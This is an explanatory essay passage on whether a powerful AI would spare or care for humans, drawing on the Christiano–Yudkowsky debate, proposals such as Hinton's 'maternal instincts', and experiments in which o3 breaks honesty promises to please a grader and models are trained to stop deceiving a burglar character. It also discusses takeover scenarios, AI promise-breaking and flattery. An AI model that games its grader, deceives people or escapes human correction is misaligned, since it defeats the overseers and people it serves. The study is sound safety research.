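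These objections make the human record harder to interpret. The world spends about 0.15% (1,500 millionths) of its income on conservation, but protecting a species is different from giving individual animals what they want. Still, even if only a hundredth of what Americans give to environmental and animal charities went to helping individual animals, that would be about eight millionths of national income. Humans probably pass Christiano's test, although they spend far more on using animals than on helping them.

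A single kind species can be strong evidence that kindness is common among intelligent species. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one intelligent species in a million is even slightly kind, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that half are. If the first species they examine is kind, they should become more than 99.9% sure that half are.

The calculation would be worthless if people had chosen to ask about kindness because they have it, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, even if the species had no kindness of its own. This defends asking about kindness in general, but it is a weaker defence of any particular version of kindness, since humans may have defined that version to fit their own idea of what it means to treat the weak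 well.

The larger problem is that AI systems don't come from the process that produced humans. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks aliens might have something like a 5% chance of being kind and AI almost none. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track every favour and relative. They were usually allied with the people around them, and they used empathy to predict one another.

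Christiano thinks that a long list of causes makes kindness more likely in other minds, because they will have accidents of their own. Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. If ten independent causes each add to kindness, their average varies only about a third as much as any one of them, so few species would be far from typical. But if kindness needs all ten, and each has an even chance of occurring, it arises about once in a thousand cases.

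Animal evidence suggests several separate routes to helping. Rats free companions partly for company, deer approach the cries of other species' young, and a dolphin raised a calf that kept seeking her out. This fits Christiano's view better than the idea that helping arises through a single series of steps, all of them necessary. But all these animals are mammals that depend on their mothers when young, so their behavior is little evidence about an AI that has never needed or given care.

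### Kindness learned from human text

Language models have one connection to human kindness that aliens lack, because developers train them to imitate people. Christiano also points out that the models operate among people who expect them to appear kind, and that being kind to humans is a good strategy during training.

Yudkowsky usually replies that a learner often acquires something other than what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who ate nourishing food and had children, but their descendants invented ice cream and condoms. Training an AI to be kind might similarly make it want something that only resembles kindness. Christiano finds this argument one-sided because humans stayed somewhat kind in circumstances very unlike those in which they evolved, and the pressures on them to be kind seem weaker than those on AI.

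Another commenter asked why a model that picked up a trace of kindness from humans couldn't also pick up a desire to watch its enemies suffer or to use arbitrary power. Christiano called it "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happens to humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He was arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care what happens to us.

Human writing contains both kindness and cruelty, and the tests of current models show that they can reproduce either. Changing one word to make the character selfish instead of generous cut one model's giving by more than half. Training on human text therefore makes a model less likely to be completely indifferent than a system that had never seen any. But we can't tell from this which of the characters a model can imitate would control its behavior if the model became powerful.

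### What reward training favours

After learning to imitate people, models go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores their outputs. A model that tries to get high scores behaves like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader scores outputs as the developers would.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict between what a grader rewards and what company leaders prefer. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from earlier and later in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse.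 The documents did not depict AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then did coding tasks in which it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
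| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the later version's odds by 68. Later versions also followed the grader more across 14 coding tests of arbitrary style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users, company leaders and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

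The trend varied between tests, all of which involved coding, where graders have a strong influence. Safety training might also have changed the results. But a separate experiment gave a result in the same direction. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A model like the later o3 would probably treat people well when it thought a grader wanted that. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties such a model to its developers' intentions when no grader is present. This weakens the case for expecting kindness from a model that behaves kindly in training. The model could still have some kindness, because the experiment only measures which of two conflicting preferences wins. If the model cared just enough to give people a millionth of its resources, that preference would lose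 nearly every time, and a few hundred trials could not detect it.

Theoretical work suggests why the grader's influence might grow. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out very rare. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well across many environments.

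For example, suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, each with a starting strength of 0.1. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, which starts at one millionth. Each round of training doubles the strength of the general strategy and of the habit for that round's task. After 20 rounds on a single kind of task, the habit is still 100,000 times as strong as the general strategy. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only twice and reaches 0.4, while the general strategy doubles 20 times and reaches about 1.05.

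Kindness could spread in the same way if it were rewarded in many kinds of task, but it seldom improves a score in mathematics or coding. If human text makes kindness strong before reinforcement learning begins, the training may strengthen it further, provided that something still rewards it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's initial traits affect what it learns during reinforcement learning, including "rich-get-richer" effects.

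### A small concern among larger aims

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives kindness many chances to appear. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences and each had one chance in 1,000 of being kind, it would have a 63% chance of at least one kind preference.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI's preferences would be independent. People who want to preserve nature, for example, might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, because they also dislike suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change us in some ways to suit its other aims.

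A small weight on human welfare also need not give humans a small share of the resources. Let *x* be the share that goes to humans and *w* the weight the AI puts on it. If both humans and the AI's other projects bring diminishing returns, the AI might maximise

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

The best choice is then *x* = *w*, so a weight of a millionth gives humans a millionth of everything. But if returns don't diminish, the AI maximises

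*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

and humans get nothing unless *w* is more than a half.

Christiano's argument can hold without diminishing returns if the AI cares whether existing people live, because survival is all or nothing. The AI then spares them whenever *wh* > *c*, the same condition as for any rescue that requires a sacrifice. Suppose that at full weight (*w* = 1) it would value our survival as much as everything else it could do with the Sun. If *w* is one millionth, it would still value our survival about 2,200 times as much as the sunlight the Earth needs.

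For its kindness to save us, the AI must care about the people who actually exist. If it only wants something humanlike, it may find a better way to get that with the same resources. Soares thinks an AI that cares a little about "something kinda like humans" is moderately likely, but he expects it to build an optimised imitation, which he would count as killing us. He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having horses in particular.

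Keeping people alive could also take more resources than Christiano assumes. An AI willing to use only a small amount to keep someone alive won't help if it has already taken the Earth apart, because food, air and shelter would then take far more to produce. It would have to care enough to leave the planet alone.

### Competition among AI systems

The calculations so far assume one AI that can do as it likes. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), calls this "AI monotheism" and contrasts it with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. Under competition, even an AI that wants to spare humans may lose out to one that doesn't.

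People may at first decide which AIs survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of one AI agent, which persist or disappear according to what humans reward. An assistant might have to choose between sending a document and withholding it, for instance. All the copies face the same situation at once, so if they all make the choice that people don't reward, none survives. In a simple version of such a model, where people reward sending with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the copies send, the population grows fastest when

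*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

is largest, which happens at *f* = *p*. If people reward withholding a tenth of the time, selection favours copies that withhold a tenth of the time. Human rewards can thus sustain even fairly rare forms of restraint, but only while humans hand them out.

After a takeover, competition could erode an AI's kindness, though perhaps very slowly. Christiano calls the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness trivial. An AI that gave up a millionth of its growth in each generation to be kind would take about 700,000 generations to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival. A program that replaced itself daily would reach that point in about 1,900 years, much sooner than an animal with long generations, such as a whale.

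A war between AIs would be much more dangerous. Suppose two AIs can each double their industry every month, and one waits a month to avoid making the Earth uninhabitable. By waiting, it would give up almost nothing compared with everything in the reachable universe, but it would have half its rival's industry. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also worries that a fairly weak AI might kill many people to win control, or that an AI might have some other preference that conflicts with our survival.

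Some people reply that an AI could compete ruthlessly now and be kind later, since a far-sighted agent would see that it must survive first. Powerful AIs might also agree not to fight over the Earth. Either approach could preserve the AI's kindness, but if the AI delays acting on it, people who die in the meantime won't benefit.

### Help that people would not want

Yudkowsky grants that a very small amount of care would be enough to spare us. But in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he says "caring a very tiny fraction is basically the same problem as 100% caring". He compares it to having a computer run Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

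The analogy works if care for humans is complicated and developers must specify all of it, but it works less well if partial care can do some good. For example, people can help a hedgehog by lifting it out of a drain, even though they have not worked out everything that is good for it.

Soares doubts that an AI's attempts to help would be so harmless. He says an AI might grant wishes in a way that left only "the most careful and conscientious humans" alive and well. He also asks what it would do with a baby, whose present preferences don't include growing up. Christiano replies that ordinary kind people change their approach when the creature they are helping hates it. He notes that respect for others often involves "autonomy and self-determination", and thinks an AI could avoid killing everyone without first working out what we would want if we were wiser.

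In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give several other examples of how an AI's care could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer our development towards something it preferred. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, or put human minds into a simulation in which the first people to master the controls became permanent dictators.

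Most of these futures are terrible, but humans survive in many of them, at least for a while. The list therefore supports Soares's claim that a good future is a narrow target better than the claim that everyone would die. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more plausible that an AI would keep the people already alive and reshape them.

Misdirected care can kill, however. Capuchins on Jicarón carried baby howler monkeys around gently until some of the babies apparently starved. An intelligent AI wouldn't make that mistake, because it would understand that babies need milk. The remaining danger is that it would understand what we wanted but prefer its own idea of what was good for us.

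Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks an AI might begin with something like human kindness and then lose it by thinking further, because he doesn't expect the concept of kindness to be "robust to cosmic levels of optimization pressure". Modern people stopped providing for the gods and spirits their ancestors believed in because they stopped thinking in those terms, and they don't feel that this made them cruel. An AI might likewise come to regard "existing weak agents" as a confused category and give its consideration to other possible minds instead.

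Christiano answered that this is really a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for longer, and that most people would find it hard to believe. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself into something it now found horrifying. Habryka replied that the process could horrify us without horrifying the AI.

In a small test using students' meals, reflection slightly widened concern for animals. Adults' readiness to put one person ahead of many dogs suggests that growing up can narrow that concern. Neither finding is much evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself, so Habryka's doubt is more a reason for uncertainty than for expecting no kindness.

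### Restraint that pays

An AI might also spare people because it benefits from them. An economics paper from November 2025 argues that a powerful AI may gain from human prosperity. The economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit" shows how this could work. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays and taxes the same people every year has a reason to let them prosper.

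Suppose people would produce 100 units if the AI took nothing, and less as it took more. At a tax rate *t*, they produce 100(1 − *t*) units and the AI collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when the rate is one half. A selfish AI would therefore take 25 units and leave people the other 25. But if it could use the same land and energy to produce 30 units without people, it would do better to replace them.

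Trade has the same weakness. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, specialising and trading saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive country five hours in 50. But the law only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Nor could horses save their jobs by working for hay that cost less than running a car.

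If an AI benefits from people, they can repay its help, so by definition there is no power gap between them. Restraint based on people's usefulness becomes less secure as they become less productive, which is when they need help most. Real kindness would not depend on what people produce, although competition or a better substitute could still defeat it.

A bargain made in advance would be hard to enforce. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Programs that can read and verify each other's code can make binding agreements, which MIRI researchers proved for some simple cases, but humans can't inspect an AI well enough to know what it will do after it becomes far more capable. Europeans came from a culture that valued promises, yet they broke treaties with Native Americans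 once the tribes could no longer resist.

Christiano mentions some stranger reasons for restraint. People who kept control of their own AI might simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare humans in the hope of a reward. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. In both cases the AI acts for its own benefit, and it would stop if it became confident that it would get nothing in return.

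## Proposals to build care for the weak into AI

Nobody can be sure that a powerful AI would be kind by default, so several people have proposed ways to make it kind. Most of these proposals copy something that may lead animals or people to help, such as the caregiving instinct, the overlap between one's own feelings and another's, or the drives that make kindness rewarding.

### Hinton's AI mothers

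In the best-known proposal, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that people should give AI "maternal instincts" rather than plan on dominating it. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton thinks so because he expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and get more control. He called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

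Babies can control their mothers because mothers evolved to respond to them. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton says evolution put "a huge amount of work" into that response. Zhao (2025), who interviewed him, adds that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. Hinton is therefore proposing to copy the caregiving instinct, in which helplessness triggers help, into AI. If that worked, people's weakness would be a reason for the AI to protect them.

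Hinton has repeated the proposal many times since, and told *The Telegraph* that "if we don't do that, we're toast". In 2026 he made it on Canadian radio in February, at a summit in New York in late May, in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna and at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October. The New York talk started an argument with cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In Tenerife he questioned whether developers could make an AI's protective drive last once the AI could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

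He had given a partial answer in Las Vegas, where he said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die". This is a good argument about deliberate changes. A parent who loves a child would not take a pill to stop loving it, even if life would be easier without the child. But an AI could also lose its care by accident. If it rewrites itself 100 times, and each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving its care intact, the chance that the care survives them all is about 37%. With a 99.9% chance each time, it is about 90%. An AI that cared about people would presumably check its rewrites carefully, but its checks would have to be very reliable.

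### Objections to the maternal model

The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to build such care into AI. Hinton himself said in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to do it technically (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*). When someone asked him that November whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". One commenter on the LessWrong post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* wrote that they would feel a lot better about humanity's prospects if anyone had any idea how to carry out Hinton's suggestion.

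Another objection is that maternal care is selective. It evolved because a baby carries copies of its mother's genes, and people have no such link to an AI. This doesn't rule out a maternal AI, because the instinct responds to cues rather than genes, which is why deer approach the cries of seals. But an AI that responded to cues of helplessness might respond more strongly to animals, other AI models or a program designed to seem needy than to people. Mothers also put their own children ahead of other people's, so an AI mother might protect its owner at the expense of everyone else. And some mothers don't provide care at all. Binti Jua, the gorilla who picked up the boy at Brookfield Zoo, had been rejected by her own mother.

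A commenter on the same LessWrong post suggests, as devil's advocate, that cats have come closest to controlling a more intelligent species, largely by co-opting people's maternal instinct. Cats live well with people, but their owners also neuter them, often keep them indoors and decide when to have them put down, usually out of concern for their welfare.

A baby's control over its mother is similarly narrow. It can get milk or company by crying, but it can't refuse a vaccination or choose where to live. We accept this because babies don't know what is good for them and will eventually grow up. Adult humans have considered wishes, and compared with an AI that kept improving, they might never count as grown up. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a related objection when she called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals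 a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees with her and argues for governance and accountability instead of AI mothers.

Boran also calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. The biology supports her to some extent, since fathers and other helpers provide much of the care in several species, including ours, so the mechanism doesn't require a mother. Hinton could refer to parental instincts without changing his argument, but he would still have to explain how to create them.

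The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism Boran summarises, objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He thinks a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee good behaviour once its incentives changed. Simple agents without hormones will feed a partner if its distress worsens their own state, so the objection about chemistry is weak. His point about incentives is stronger, because language models have changed their behaviour considerably according to what they believed a grader wanted.

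Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, presented Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. In TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, he proposes to "hardwire" AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two ideas are less similar than LeCun suggests. His AI would take orders, while Hinton, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), wants something like a mother rather than an obedient assistant. LeCun's approach keeps people in charge, so there is no power gap as long as it works, whereas Hinton's is meant for a time when people are no longer in charge.

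### Raising a program to fetch water

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to build a very small version of Hinton's idea with the roles reversed. He argues that a machine has to be a child that learns to care before it can be a mother, so in his version one neural network raises another.

In his simulated world, people sometimes ask for water, and the child network has two steps in which to bring it. It can also earn a reward by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first. A fixed scale scores an outcome 1 if it does no harm, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered and 0 if someone is poisoned. The child learns to rate each action by the worst harm that would still follow if it chose well afterwards. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child does no immediate harm by working on its own task, but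 it then has too little time to replace and deliver the water, so the action rates only 0.2.

During training, the mother network blocks harmful actions and carries out the right one instead, and the child learns to reproduce its judgements. After the mother network is removed, the child uses its own reward to choose only among actions rated at least 0.5, if there are any.

The veto matters because if other people's interests only have a weight, a large enough reward can override them. Suppose the child instead multiplied each action's reward by its rating. Bringing water earns 3 in thanks and has a rating of 1, for a total of 3. Ignoring the request has a rating of 0.2, so the child would ignore it whenever its own task was worth more than 15. With the veto, no reward is large enough to make the child ignore the request. Similarly, a person who would harm an animal for enough money is using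 a weight rather than a veto.

The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In an earlier attempt, Balogh trained the mother network only on situations that arose from the child's current behaviour. Its visible error was about one in a million, but its error across all possible combinations of situation and action was 13% to 27%. A caregiver can therefore look almost perfect until circumstances change. Training the network on actions the child had not chosen solved the problem.

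The guarantees depend on a world with only 27 kinds of situation, a list of harms that the designer wrote and a veto that the child cannot remove. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, as Hinton thinks a caring AI would, and he did not test a child more capable than its mother. The experiment is better evidence for the value of a protected veto than for Hinton's hope that an AI would preserve its own tendency to care.

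He also proves that if a learner's goal and inputs don't include what happens to the other party, relabelling which outcomes are harmful makes no difference to what it learns. This counts against the idea that concern would appear by itself in such a learner. But the theorem doesn't apply to language models, which learn from text full of accounts of what happens to other people.

### Making a model treat others like itself

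Another proposal is based on the perception–action model of empathy, in which seeing someone in distress activates one's own representation of distress. Brain responses to one's own distress and to someone else's overlap more than usual in people who perform extreme acts of altruism, and less than usual in people with psychopathic traits. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites these findings as a reason to increase the same overlap in AI.

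They give a language model two prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers record the model's internal activity at one layer in each case, as two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, and measure the difference by

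(1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

where *n* is the length of the lists. Further training then reduces this number. The idea is that the model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob's question as it would its own, it should give Bob an honest answer.

In the main test, the model and Bob both want the valuable object, only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The "treasure hunt" is a different story, which the training did not cover and in which all three models were deceptive nearly every time beforehand:

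| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after training | Deceptive in treasure hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74% | 73% | 17% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

The training had little effect on general ability, and in the two larger models the drop in deception carried over well to new stories. In Mistral, it barely carried over to the treasure hunt, and in a new story about escaping from a locked room, deception fell only from 99% to 59%.

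It is less clear that the models became more honest, let alone more caring. In the paired prompts, you would naturally suggest to yourself the room with the object you want to steal. The models may have learned only to name the room with the valuable object, which is also the honest answer in the main test. A good control would be a story in which honesty means naming the other room. Strangely, asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Perhaps they were playing the part of a thief, or did not treat "recommending" a room to a burglar as a matter of honesty.

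Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the method on simple agents that move around a simulated space. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and had learned to lure a second agent to the wrong one because it was rewarded for doing so. The training made the first agent's internal activity similar whether or not the second agent was nearby. The first agent then behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent that acts the same with or without others nearby may just be ignoring them. Ignoring others is enough to stop an agent from deceiving them, but it would also keep the agent from helping someone who was drowning.

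Another objection is that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from others. If someone wants coffee, the AI should bring that person coffee, not get one for itself. After the training, the models could still say where Bob believed an object to be, with 95% to 100% accuracy, so they had not completely confused themselves with him. But that tested their understanding of Bob's beliefs, not his wishes. The objection is more serious for a later step the researchers suggest, which is to increase the overlap between the AI's preferences and the user's. An AI that treated a person's wishes like its own might give people what it would want in their place.

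### Human social drives as a reward

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI that would learn much as the brain does, wants to understand the innate drives behind human kindness well enough to write something similar into a machine's reward. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint from the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas start with almost no learned content and learn during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain fixed, evolved circuits that supply the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns, such as a positive reward for eating when hungry and a negative one for pain.

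Byrnes suspects that one such circuit produces much of our social behaviour. In *Social drives 1*, he divides its rewards into four kinds, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us:

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
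| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

If a brain punished us only for seeing a large spider, we would soon learn to close our eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by also punishing the belief that a spider is nearby, and that sympathy works the same way, so a friend's suffering troubles us even when the friend is far away. If he is right, an engineer could build an agent that gained nothing by moving out of range of a distressed partner, because it would still know that its partner was suffering and find this unpleasant.

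People still find ways to avoid the discomfort of sympathy. They think about something else, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or not really a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes also thinks we feel less sympathy for people who seem unimportant to us. To a superintelligence, a human might seem about as important as a shrimp does to most of us. A faithful copy of human sympathy would then be very weak, even though people would need it most from an AI with that much power over them.

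Sympathy can also lead people to override what others want. Byrnes thinks it gives us some motivation to put antidepressants in an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, and that it contributed to lobotomies in the past. He thinks the wish for approval usually stops us, because we want the people we help to be glad of it. He is writing about humans, but if the same holds for AI, one answer to the worry about overbearing AI mothers might be to make an AI care what people think of it as well as how they feel. However, an AI that wanted approval might also learn to flatter people or to hide what would upset them.

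Copying everything would be worse, because half of the table consists of reasons to enjoy hurting people. An engineer would have to leave out the bottom row or make sure the AI never saw humans as enemies. Byrnes does not claim to know how. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the question of what code would produce good social motives "an unsolved problem", and in a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* he says he did not mean to suggest that approval would definitely solve it.

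He is much more confident that kindness won't appear without such work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that a superintelligence would by default be callous and willing to lie whenever that benefited it, despite the evidence from humans and language models. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards. Millidge argues that another person's pain resembles our own closely enough for the prediction to carry over. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

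That reply also counts against self-other overlap. Byrnes thinks that in a brain, a desire lasts only if the reward keeps confirming it. An AI that kept learning this way would gradually lose kindness that its developers had trained into it once, unless something kept rewarding the kindness. The weights of today's language models mostly stop changing when training ends, so the problem is less urgent for them than for the AI he has in mind.

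### Partners that can never repay

An informal forum proposal from 2026 suggests changing the partners an AI trains with. Agents that learn to cooperate with each other mostly learn reciprocity, which stops working when the other party can't repay. People would be unable to repay a superintelligence. The proposal would therefore add training partners that can never give anything back, such as a silent turtle, which can't reward or resist anyone, and a fierce Chihuahua, which is weak but hostile. Nobody has tested the idea, and its author describes it as a layperson's brainstorm.

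The diagnosis is plausible, since some models in the pool game took a large share in the last round, when restraint could no longer benefit them. The remedy also has some biological support. Rats that had lived with another strain freed strangers of that strain, so experience with some members of a group can lead to helping others in it.

A turtle can't reward an agent for helping it, so an agent that learns from rewards will help turtles only if its designers reward it for doing so. The agent might then learn to help turtles only when a grader is watching, which is indirect reciprocity, and o3's growing tendency to follow the grader suggests that this is a real risk. A fair test would reward the agent for helping some kinds of weak creatures during training, then introduce a new kind when the agent had good reason to believe that nobody would score it. If the agent still helped when doing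 so interfered with its own task, the training would have taught it more than how to please graders.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a mathematical model in which AI systems can benefit from being kind to humans. It starts from Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people well because they depend on us. If disasters sometimes destroy many AI systems at once, and people then restore mainly the ones that treated them well, good behaviour helps protect a system from permanent loss.

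For example, suppose the number of hostile AIs grows by 100% in a normal year and the number of kind ones by 90%. In one year out of ten, a failure instead destroys 99% of the hostile AIs but only half of the kind ones, because people restore the kind ones. Over many years, the hostile AIs grow by about 18% a year on average and the kind ones by about 66%. But if the hostile AIs learn to restore themselves just as well, they grow by about 74% a year and overtake the kind ones.

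This insurance would fail once AI systems no longer needed people. In the model, alignment can also erode when restrictions on deploying AI disappear, even after people have established it. The paper concludes that training alone is not enough and that incentives must sustain alignment. That is a problem for the turtle proposal too, because however well an AI learned to help those that can't repay, competition could later favour AIs that didn't help them.

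### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers also write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and those its actions affect. A long, unranked list of things to weigh when a request could do harm includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. Anthropic also asks Claude to act like a good newcomer to the world and to respect what it could not replace, including in nature.

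This gives animals some weight but doesn't specify how much. Someone planning to sell cricket protein bars might get a paragraph about the crickets' welfare, a single sentence or nothing, and any of these could be consistent with the document. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since Anthropic says it generally prefers to rely on the model's judgement instead of strict rules. The weight Claude gives to animals therefore depends on its training, and only tests of its behaviour can show how much that is.

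In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its other ethical values during the current period, because training might have given Claude bad values without Claude or anyone else noticing. Anthropic is therefore not relying on having made Claude kind. This precaution is sensible while people can still correct the model, but it offers no protection once they can't, which is the situation Hinton's proposal is meant for.
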